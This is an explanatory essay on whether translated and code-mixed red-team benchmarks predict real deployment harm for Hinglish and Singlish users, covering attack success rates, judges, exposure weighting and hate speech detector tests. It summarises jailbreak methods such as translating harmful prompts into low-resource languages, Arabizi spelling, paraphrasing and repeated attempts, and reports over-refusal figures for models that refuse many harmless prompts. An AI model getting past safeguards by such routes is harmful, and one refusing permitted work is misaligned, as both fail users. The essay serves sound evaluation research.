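# Predicting deployment harm from synthetic multilingual red-team benchmarks

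## The prediction problem and the terms it needs

Developers of large language models usually test them for safety before release. One standard test is the red-team benchmark, a fixed set of harmful or adversarial prompts used to measure how often a model gives an unsafe answer. Most of these benchmarks were first written in English. To cover other languages, researchers translate the English prompts, fill templates with words from the target language, or have a program mix two languages in one sentence. These methods are quick and cheap, but it is unclear whether a model's failure rate on such prompts predicts what it will do when people write to it in the mixed and regional forms of language they use every day.

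Suppose a model answers unsafely on 2% of a benchmark's English prompts and on 12% of the same prompts after translation. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports a similar gap for the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, with 2.8% in English and 10.7% after translation. The hypothetical model's developer wants to release it in India and Singapore, where many users will write in Hinglish or Singlish. Hinglish mixes Hindi and English within a sentence, and *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes it as the default in everyday typing for hundreds of millions of bilingual speakers. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes Singlish as an English-based creole that blends in Malay, Hokkien and Tamil.

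The company must now predict how many of these users will get unsafe answers. Neither percentage answers this, because neither test included Hinglish or Singlish. Nothing in the tests supports assuming that a half-English sentence fails at a rate between 2% and 12%.

### The score and what it leaves out

The developer's two percentages are attack success rates. An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a benchmark's harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely, according to a judge, so 30 unsafe answers to 250 prompts give an ASR of 12%. The judge is the person, model or rule that decides whether a response is unsafe. A very simple judge is a program that searches each response for set phrases of refusal. Many studies now use a second language model, and its instructions can change the ASR a good deal. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports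 that DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of one judge model's instructions.

The company needs a different quantity, the deployment harm rate, which is the share of real conversations in which the model produces a defined unsafe output. If 40 chats in a random sample of 100,000 Hinglish chats contained such an output, the rate would be 0.04% (again an illustrative number). This rate depends partly on exposure, which is how often a given kind of request occurs in a given language form in real traffic.

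A synthetic prompt comes from translation, template filling or machine generation rather than from real use. An example is an English request for help with fraud that Google Translate has turned into Zulu. Natural text is what people write for their own purposes, such as a complaint on a neighbourhood forum. A prompt can combine the two. Chua and colleagues collected real Singlish comments from local web forums and used templates to turn them into instructions for a chatbot, so the prompts keep much of the original wording but the requests are invented.

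The two features of natural text that matter most here are code-switching and dialect. Code-switching, also known as code-mixing, is the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, as when someone begins a question in Hindi and finishes it in English. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language. In African American English, for instance, "she be working" means that she works regularly. Singlish raises the same testing problem as a dialect, however it is classified.

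Spelling can also affect whether a model responds safely. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) cites work on models that stayed safe when users wrote Arabic in its standard script but produced unsafe responses when they wrote it in Arabizi, the Latin-letter spelling that many Arabic speakers use online. The paper criticizes most safety tests for taking one language at a time and so missing how multilingual people write.

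The developer's question is about predictive validity, the degree to which a test score predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. A benchmark has predictive validity if, for example, the languages with the highest ASR also have the most failures per harmful request in real conversations. Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble real use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats both as parts of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

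*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) gives a good example of poor ecological validity. The makers of a large dataset of questions about photographs had blind users partly in mind, but they collected the questions by telling sighted workers to stump a smart robot.

A test can have one of these two kinds of validity without the other, though people often confuse them. A blood test, for example, looks nothing like the illness it predicts. Similarly, a set of stilted translated prompts might still forecast real failures quite well if models fail on stilted and natural requests for the same reasons. Unnatural wording is therefore a reason to doubt and check a forecast, but it does not refute the forecast.

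A more specific reason for doubt is the dataset artifact, a pattern created by how a dataset was built. A model or a score can depend on this pattern instead of on what the dataset was meant to measure. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes the classic case. Crowd workers received a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. They often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, and a model could guess the label well from the second sentence alone.

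Translated safety prompts can also retain content specific to the source culture. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native speakers examined 30 accurately translated prompts with unusually large safety gaps between languages and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of them, such as a mention of the FBI or a slur specific to the United States. A model's score on such a prompt may partly reflect how foreign the prompt is.

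### How translation became the usual method

People had tried to get around safeguards with ciphers, Morse code and mixed-language prompts before anyone systematically measured plain translation. Two papers from October 2023 did most to establish multilingual red-teaming as a form of measurement. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 unsafe instructions of AdvBench, an English benchmark, into twelve languages. They sent the results to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, compared with 79% in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

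Later papers often quote the 79% without explaining that it counts an instruction as a success if GPT-4 complied in any one of four languages. That is a fair model of an attacker who keeps trying. The rates for the individual languages were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani. The rate for Hindi, which the paper classes as high-resource, was 6.5%. Someone who speaks Zulu does not ask each question in four languages, so 53% is the better starting point for Zulu, although it was measured on machine-translated AdvBench instructions. The lower rates for Hmong and Guarani do not show better safeguards, because about two thirds of the replies in those languages were too unclear to count either way. Yong and colleagues asked for follow-up work with human translations and natural inputs from speakers.

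The other paper, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), introduced MultiJail, a dataset of 315 harmful English prompts and their translations by native speakers into nine languages. Of the English prompts, 15 came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a red-teaming collection published by Anthropic. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the English prompts and 12.7% of the Bengali ones. ChatGPT, the weaker model, gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of the Bengali prompts. On average, the unsafe rate was roughly three times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource languages.

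Deng and colleagues concluded from this that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times more likely to come across harmful content unintentionally. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the prompts came from people trying to make models misbehave, and the translators were told to keep the original meaning. The results show that these models failed more often on a given harmful request when it was in Bengali. MultiJail has no data on how often Bengali speakers make such requests or how they word them.

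Translation remained common partly because it was cheap and made results easier to compare across languages. In 2023 Google charged two cents per thousand characters, so translating 500 prompts of a hundred characters each cost about a dollar per language. If every language gets the same requests, a difference in ASR looks like a difference in safeguards, whereas separately written prompts might be harder in one language than in another.

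Multilingual red-team prompts were also scarce. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and costly, that human red-teamers rarely cover smaller languages at scale, and that language models often refuse to write or translate harmful prompts. Safety research has also focused on English. The 2025 survey of multilingual safety research found that English-only safety papers at the main computational linguistics venues outnumbered multilingual and non-English ones by 5 papers in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and that even Chinese received about a tenth of the attention that English did.

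Translation has always been one method among several. Of the 242 datasets counted in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), which covers multilingual evaluation generally and not just safety, 35% are translations from English and 53% are original. Among safety benchmarks, the Aya red-teaming set contains prompts that people wrote directly in eight languages, and *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines native, translated and culturally adapted material. But some recent work still relies on translation, such as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), whose harmful prompts are 199 English ones that Claude Opus translated into five Indian languages. Translation is convenient, but according to *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), translated benchmarks inherit the harm structure of their English source. They would miss a scam or an insult that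 exists only in Singapore, for example.

### Finding a weakness, ranking, and forecasting a rate

Developers use benchmark scores to find weaknesses, to rank models or languages, and to forecast the rate of harm in deployment. Each use needs different evidence, and much of the trouble with multilingual scores arises when people treat evidence for one use as evidence for another.

Finding a weakness requires the least evidence. One confirmed unsafe answer is enough, no matter how odd the prompt was or how many other prompts failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof". In a small recent example, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) ran 75 harmful prompts against the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no unsafe answers in English, but 35 among 375 responses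 to machine translations of the prompts into five languages. With so few prompts per language, the individual rates are very uncertain, but the weakness exists if the automated judge got at least some of the 35 right. Yong and Deng and their colleagues also fully succeeded in finding weaknesses. The main limit, which Gaikwad stresses, is that even a thorough search of a fixed list finds only the harms somebody put on it.

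Ranking by ASR is valid only if the scores measure the same thing, and often they don't. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined a published comparison in which one attack method had an ASR of 89% and another had 31%. The first method was credited with a success if any of 392 responses to a prompt was unsafe, while the second had only one response per prompt. If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The comparison therefore gave little evidence about which method was better. The GPT-4 figure that counts a success in any of four languages is calculated the same way on a smaller scale.

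The way researchers combine scores across languages can also reverse a ranking. In one table of harmlessness scores from the 2025 survey, ChatGPT has a higher average across languages than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 to 82.2) but a lower score on the worst language (62.6 to 70.1).

A ranking of models can be correct even when their scores contain considerable error. If awkward translation adds five percentage points to every model's attack success rate (ASR), the order of the models stays the same, but a forecast based on those rates includes the error.

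Forecasting also requires prompts that represent what users will ask, in realistic wording and proportions. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a prompt drawn from some distribution of harmful prompts will get an unsafe answer. For a forecast, that distribution must match the harmful prompts that the deployed system receives. Benchmark makers seldom try to match it. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their items.

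Yet people often treat the scores as probabilities. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They recommend calling these proportions "observed frequency", because "probability" encourages readers to generalise. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether a benchmark exists and whether it validates a claim about deployment.

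Success at finding weaknesses therefore does not show that a benchmark can forecast deployment harm. It can even be a reason for doubt, because people who hunt for weaknesses keep the prompts that work. Chua and colleagues built part of their Singlish benchmark by having one model write prompts against five existing safety filters and saving those that the filters misjudged. This is a sensible way to find blind spots, but because the prompts were saved for causing failures, the failure rate on them mostly measures how well the search went, at least for those filters and similar ones.

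A benchmark can also underestimate harm, since a fixed list leaves out local harms and translation may remove the slang that expresses them. Gaikwad suggests reading his percentages as a lower bound, arguing that fully localised prompts get past English-centred filters more often. He may be right about the filters, but his percentages give neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share of real conversations that go wrong, because almost all real conversations contain no request like those in the test prompts.

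### Unsafe answers and wrongful refusals

So far, harm has meant an unsafe answer, such as help with a fraud or dangerous advice to someone in distress. A deployed system can also harm people by refusing their harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal, or by flagging their harmless messages as abusive. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both kinds of harm come from judging a message by its vocabulary and surface form instead of by what it does. Such a filter can mistake an affectionate insult in Singlish for abuse and let through a polite message that asks a child to keep a secret. They admit that the evidence for false alarms comes mostly from dialects of English and the evidence for missed harm mostly from low-resource languages, so the claim that both fall on the same people is largely an inference.

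The developer in the example therefore needs two forecasts for Hinglish and two for Singlish, and an ASR informs only one of each pair. A model can reach a very low ASR by refusing almost everything. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the open model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to under 1% of harmful prompts and refused 45.1% of the harmless ones on the same track. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. In *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, models also often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, in both English and the African languages.

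These percentages have the same limitation as an ASR because they come from test prompts. They do not measure the share of ordinary conversations that end in a wrongful refusal. A developer also cannot treat the two problems separately because, as Sabadin and colleagues note, making a filter less sensitive to spare speakers of a dialect gives those speakers less protection from abuse.

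## From attack success rate to harm rate

An ASR describes how a model handled one list of test prompts. To forecast harm in deployment, a developer also has to know how often people make such requests, and how often the model goes wrong when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A short formula combines these quantities:

harm rate = Σ [exposure(l, c) × failure rate(l, c)] + failures on harmless requests

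Here l is a language form, such as English or Hinglish, and c is a category of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. Exposure(l, c) is the share of all conversations in which someone makes a harmful request of category c in form l. Failure rate(l, c) is the share of those conversations in which the model gives an unsafe answer. Σ means adding up the product of these two numbers for every pair of language form and category. The last term is the share of all conversations that contain no harmful request but still end in an unsafe output.

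A red-team benchmark has no data on exposure, because its makers decided how many prompts to write for each category. It also has no data on the last term, because all its prompts are harmful. It provides only an estimate of the failure rate, based on synthetic prompts. A developer who puts the ASR into the formula assumes that the model fails as often on the benchmark's prompts as on the requests that people write themselves, in the same language form and category.

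### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the ASR is 2% on English prompts and 12% on Hinglish ones. Harmful English requests occur in 1% of all conversations and harmful Hinglish requests in 0.1%. If the ASRs equal the natural failure rates, then out of 100,000 conversations:

- English: 100,000 × 1% × 2% = 20 unsafe answers
- Hinglish: 100,000 × 0.1% × 12% = 12 unsafe answers

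The ASR is six times as high in Hinglish as in English, but English produces more harm because its exposure is ten times as high. The language with the lower ASR produces more harm whenever it has the higher exposure and the ratio of the exposures is larger than the ratio of the ASRs.

Hinglish speakers can face more risk than English speakers even though fewer of the failures occur in Hinglish. Suppose that 95% of the conversations are in English and 5% in Hinglish. The 20 English failures then occur in 95,000 conversations, or about 21 per 100,000, while the 12 Hinglish failures occur in only 5,000, or 240 per 100,000. A Hinglish conversation is more than eleven times as likely to go wrong. The developer can use the failure counts to find where most of the harm occurs, but needs the rates to find which users bear the most risk. A developer that looks only at the total will tend to neglect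 small language communities.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed ASR. If the ASR for natural Hinglish requests is 24% instead of 12%, Hinglish accounts for 24 failures, again more than English.

Some evidence, all of it in English, shows how much wording matters. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated the probability that several open models would answer each version harmfully. Many of these probabilities are too small to measure by asking repeatedly, so the researchers sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and reweighted them by how likely the original model was to produce them. Paraphrasing could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia,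 Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst paraphrase.

That example is the worst of 25, and the formula needs only an average over many requests, where overestimates and underestimates can partly cancel. Angell and colleagues also found that estimates from 30% of the paraphrases were good predictors of how bad the worst of the other 70% would be. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request, all by the same writer, could appear in both groups. A developer that tests on translated English prompts but serves real Hinglish users doesn't have such a close match between its test set and its traffic.

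### Failures that nobody asked for

In the example, 98.9% of conversations contain no harmful request, so a red-team benchmark would not cover them. If the model produces an unsafe output in one in 10,000 of these conversations, that adds about 10 failures per 100,000 conversations overall, nearly as many as come from the Hinglish requests.

Such failures are hard to study because they are rare. Angell and colleagues estimated how often two open models flattered users or made things up in reply to harmless questions. They had to choose leading questions because a typical harmless prompt almost never produces either behaviour.

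Data from real conversations hint that the term is not zero. *WildChat* (2024) collects about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a public site that required no account. In April and May 2023, automated toxicity filters flagged a larger share of the chatbot's turns than of the users' turns. Some flagged replies must therefore have followed messages that the filters did not flag, although an earlier message in the same conversation may have prompted them. The share of flagged replies fell sharply after June, which *WildChat* attributes mainly to an update of OpenAI's models.

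Adding this term brings the example to about 42 failures per 100,000 conversations, or 420 a day for a service with a million daily conversations. The count depends on what the developer calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which covers only harmful answers, with broader ones that first add other non-refusals and then gibberish. The ratio between models' failure rates changes with the definition. The definition matters most in languages that a model writes badly, where many replies are neither refusals nor usable help.

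### Weighting scores by real traffic

Few benchmarks attempt any of this. Yu and colleagues, whose review found mostly pass-or-fail rates, propose a simple remedy called "calibrated frequency". For each kind of content, it multiplies the share of test prompts that a model did not refuse by the prevalence of that content in real use. They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and the prevalences from WildChat.

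In two of the four calculations in their main table, the printed factors do not multiply to the printed product. The table below gives the results per 100,000 requests.

| Category | Prevalence | Refusal rate in the main table | Result as printed | Result recomputed | Result with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 95.1% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
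| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The mismatch evidently arises because the main table swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence but leaves the prevalences in place. In the paper's appendix, the refusal rate is 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence, and the products are correct. The swap makes violence appear far ahead in the main table, but sexual content ranks first when the products are computed correctly with either set of refusal rates. In the appendix, it ranks first for all 20 models.

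The argument for weighting still holds despite the error. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by only about four percentage points, but the estimated frequency of unrefused requests differs almost tenfold. Yu and colleagues stress that they aim to estimate orders of magnitude, not precise values.

Even so, the two factors are measured on different kinds of text. The prevalences are shares of WildChat content that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, while most AIR 2024 prompts are machine-written requests that would break a rule. A user's explicit story may trigger the filter without resembling anything in the benchmark. AIR 2024 also gives ambiguous answers a middle score, but its refusal rate counts only clear refusals, so the calculation treats every ambiguous answer as a failure.

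For a multilingual forecast, the larger gap is that the prevalences are not broken down by language. They give exposure(c), but the formula needs exposure(l, c). Only about 53% of WildChat's turns are in English, and its creators note that users commonly alternate between languages. Yet a developer cannot tell from the category figures whether Hinglish speakers ask about self-harm more or less often than other users do, or in what words.

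A developer also can't safely assume that its exposure matches another service's. *WildChat* warns that anonymity may have attracted users with more toxic requests, and that people shared the link to its chatbot on Reddit. OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat but 0.16% in ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations. The rate also depends on the filter. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns, and only 3.73% were flagged by both filters. *ShareChat* (2025), a more recent dataset of conversations from five chatbots, reports toxicity in roughly 3% to 4% of conversations with Perplexity and 11% to 13% of those with Grok. A developer therefore needs a sample of its own traffic, or at least a range of plausible exposures instead of a single figure.

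Yu and colleagues also apply exposure weighting to their own benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same pass rate, with both falling below a "good" rating 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, because the calculation assumes that 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. The burden is a rough estimate that depends on assumed usage, not a count of teenagers who came to harm.

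### Frequency and severity

The harm-rate formula counts a rude joke and detailed help with a violent crime as one failure each. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as the combination of how likely a hazardous outcome is and how severe its consequences are, and the formula covers only likelihood. A developer can account for severity by weighting each category, but defensible weights are scarce. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way.

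Yu and colleagues give one example of a fuller calculation, estimating the annual copyright damages that a platform with about a thousand daily users could owe. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6%, a 1% prevalence of jailbreak attempts, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment, 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of about $31,600. The result is on the order of $10,000.

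The calculation shows how a small failure rate can still cost money, but some of its inputs are unreliable, and an error in any factor changes the result by the same proportion. The 1% covers all common jailbreaks, and nobody knows what share of them concern copyright. The typical award of $31,600 is an average on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which would be much higher if a few awards were in the millions.

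### What an attack success rate estimates

So far the ASR has entered the formula as if everyone agreed on what it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues, who treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, argue that researchers often have not decided which probability they mean. To define it, a researcher has to specify a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts:

- success criteria, which say exactly what counts as an unsafe answer to a given request
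- a goal distribution, which says what harmful requests occur and in what proportions
- conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources and the settings of the system

The judge approximates the success criteria, and the list of prompts is supposed to represent the goal distribution. For the developer's forecast, both the goal distribution and the conditions should match those of ordinary Hinglish use, but a translated benchmark seldom reproduces them.

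Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. For example, one drug's two-year survival rate shouldn't be compared with another's three-year rate to judge the drugs, however large the trials. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure the quantity it is meant to measure.

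Prompts can fail the validity requirement before anyone translates them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study that had reported success rates above 80% in that category. They found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. Many of the prompts were only questions about whether the model could do something. A high ASR on such a list is weak evidence of danger, and translating the list into ten languages would reproduce the problem in each.

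### One attempt or many

Conceptual coherence fails most clearly when researchers count attempts differently. One published comparison set results from 392 responses per prompt against results from a single response. If a request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which rises with K.

Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a study that had reported an ASR of 31% for Llama 2 7B with one attempt and no jailbreak. They sent each prompt unchanged 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and the ASR was 83% when they counted a prompt as a success if any answer was unsafe. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%, with a similar number of attempts but a different judge. Much of the apparent power of jailbreak methods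 may come from the extra attempts.

Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when they sampled one answer per request, and to 74% when they sampled 10,000. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models with the same harm rate on one attempt can have different rates over many attempts.

A single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how failures are spread over requests. For example, two models could each fail on 20% of attempts. If one always fails on the same 20 requests out of 100 and never on the others, its ASR stays at 20% however many attempts are made. If the other has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, it will almost certainly fail at least once in 49 attempts, so its best-of-49 ASR is practically 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. More random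 settings mostly left the single-attempt ASR at around 20%, but they spread small chances of failure over more requests, which raised the best-of-49 ASR.

Counting attempts differently can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attack methods on the open model Vicuna. The first method had the higher attack success rate under the original settings, 64% to 32%, but the lower one, 16% to 66%, after they limited both methods to five candidate answers. They had also cut the first method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers does not explain the whole reversal.

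Best-of-many scoring can suit a forecast if the number of attempts matches what users do. A person in distress may ask once, while someone who wants forbidden material may keep trying. In *WildChat*, seven widely copied jailbreak prompts were used 9,845 times by at most 1,297 users, an average of more than seven uses each. A single-attempt rate would understate how often such users eventually succeed, and a best-of-100 rate would greatly overstate the risk to someone who asks once.

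### Comparing one model in two languages

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote mainly about comparing attacks and systems, but their requirements apply equally to comparing one model's ASR in English and Hinglish. The definition of an unsafe answer, the system's settings and the number of attempts should be the same in both languages. The GPT-4 comparison of English with four pooled low-resource languages doesn't meet the last requirement, because pooling allows four attempts per prompt instead of one. The gap is still large after accounting for this, since four independent attempts at the English rate of below 1% would succeed less than 4% of the time, compared with 79% for the pooled languages.

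The developer must also choose which requests to compare. If it uses the same requests in both languages, a difference in ASR can show that the safeguards work less well in one of them. If it samples the harmful requests that speakers of each language really make, the difference shows in which language the model fails more often when such requests occur. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the second kind of comparison for different categories of harm, even though the requests differ in difficulty, because it describes real use, and the same reasoning holds for languages. Translated prompts can support only the first kind, so developers are wrong to report results from them as if they came from the second.

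Translating a prompt can itself be an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* separates safety evaluation, which uses a harmful prompt as written, from jailbreak evaluation, which tests whether altering the prompt weakens the safeguards. An English speaker who translates a request into Zulu to get past a filter is attempting a jailbreak, but a Zulu speaker who types the same sentence is not. The model may respond identically to both, but the two cases have different exposures, and the users may word their requests and follow up on the answers differently.

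Using identical prompts does not guarantee validity either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in a system deployed in Canada. The measurement needs one definition of toxic speech, broad enough to cover how it appears in both English and French, but different test materials suited to each language and culture. A word-for-word translation keeps the procedure constant, and for that reason the two scores may measure different things.

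The judge can also make failure rates appear to differ between languages when they do not. In one calculation by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of the requests, and a judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. Its labels still give failure rates of 60% and 46%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The same could happen with two languages.

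Translated attacks can produce much larger errors. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages, sent them to three open models and translated the replies back into English. The ASR was 96.0% when a program looked only for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply gave specific and convincing help. In 31 of the 50 final Vicuna replies they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English. If a developer had put the 96% into the harm-rate formula, most of the predicted harm would have come from replies that only repeated the user's request.

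## Toxicity detectors tested on random samples of real posts

The closest measured precedent for the developer's forecast comes from hate speech detection. A hate speech detector scores how likely a post is to be hateful, so that a platform can remove the post or send it to a moderator. Researchers have run the same detectors on sentences built from templates, on datasets collected by searching for abuse, and on random samples of real posts. A developer who goes from translated prompts to real Hinglish conversations makes a similar move from constructed text to natural text in its natural proportions.

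Toxicity detectors are an imperfect precedent for chatbots. A detector only labels a post, while a chatbot has to answer a request and can comply with one it would classify as harmful. People also write tweets for an audience and prompts to get something done, so the wording differs. The error may even go in the opposite direction, because constructed tests have mostly made detectors look better than they are in use, while a red-team benchmark made of prompts that already succeeded against some model can make a chatbot look worse. Detector results can show how much scores change when the text changes and whether the systems keep the same ranking, but they can't provide a correction factor for an ASR.

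### A random day on Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, excluding retweets. The sample has 240,000 tweets: 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from users in each of four countries whose Twitter users write mostly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya).

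Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. Hateful tweets attack people for belonging to a group ("Venezuelans are useless"), while offensive tweets are rude without targeting a group ("Stop spewing rubbish, fool"). On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are plainly harmless, so that figure is weak evidence of how often they agreed on hate.

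The researchers then tested up to five popular open detectors per language, along with the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. They also prompted two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, to label each post as hateful or not. All of these went through three kinds of test:

- HateCheck, a set of short test cases for known difficulties in hate speech detection. Many come from templates with a slot for the target group, so one sentence pattern yields a case for each group. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, class it as synthetic and count over 40,000 cases in the English original and the ten-language Multilingual HateCheck together. It covers six of the eight languages in HateDay, all but Indonesian and Turkish.
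- Academic datasets, which are real posts that earlier researchers had collected and labelled. For each language, the researchers pooled all the existing datasets and took a 10% sample.
- The random tweets.

Mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

### Why average precision falls when hate is rare

Average precision measures how well a detector ranks hateful posts above other posts. The posts are sorted from the highest score to the lowest. The precision at each hateful post is the share of posts up to and including it that are hateful, and average precision is the mean of these values. For example, if a detector ranks ten posts and the three hateful ones come first, third and sixth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the average precision is 72%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking of a long list scores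 about the same as the share of posts that are hateful.

If we replace each of the seven harmless posts with 100 posts that get the same score, only 3 of the 703 posts are hateful, or 0.4%, which matches the share in HateDay's English sample. The detector is unchanged, and each hateful post still ranks above the same proportion of the harmless ones. But the second hateful post is now in 102nd place and the third in 303rd, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/102 and 3/303, and average precision drops to 34%.

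Part of the gap between the three tests, possibly a large part, therefore comes from differences in the share of posts that are hateful. Perspective scored 58.9% on the English academic data and 10.1% on the random English tweets. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful. If this share holds for the academic data here, a detector whose scores for hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres one standard deviation apart, would have an average precision of about 59% on the academic data and about 2% on the random tweets.

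Perspective did better than that on the random tweets, so a fall from 59% to 10% is not enough to show that it separates hate from other posts worse on Twitter than in academic data. The result doesn't prove that it separates them better either, because real scores don't follow bell curves. Researchers who search for abuse also collect many rude posts that are not hateful, which are harder to tell from hate than the small talk common in a random sample.

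The low figure is still the relevant one for moderators, who have to review the harmless posts that a detector flags. For a developer forecasting a chatbot's failures, however, the rarity of harmful requests in real traffic does not lower the ASR, because every prompt in a red-team benchmark is harmful. The harm-rate formula accounts for rarity separately, through exposure. Dividing or multiplying an ASR by nine to match the change in average precision in HateDay would therefore be a mistake.

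A more stable measure is the share of all hate that moderators would catch by reviewing a fixed share of posts, starting with the highest-scoring. When hate is rare, its exact prevalence hardly affects this number. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues estimate that reviewing the top 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries. Reviewing the top 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most places but only 40% in Turkish. Reviewing the same number of tweets at random would catch 1% and 10%, so the detectors rank real posts far better than chance. However, reviewing 10% of English tweets would mean reading 5.1 million a day.

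### Whether the tests put detectors in the right order

HateDay's results are detailed enough to check whether the inflated tests at least ranked the detectors correctly. The table shows the average precision (%) of all eight detectors in English.

| Detector | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook RoBERTa | 98.7 | 55.3 | 4.2 |
| Perspective API | 95.1 | 58.9 or 52.9 | 10.1 |
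| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 | 38.8 | 4.6 |
| Aya 23 8B | 87.4 | 36.1 | 3.5 |
| BERTweet | 82.2 | 38.2 | 9.0 |
| DehateBERT | 75.0 | 48.7 | 7.2 |
| HateXplain BERT | 74.3 | 47.2 | 2.5 |
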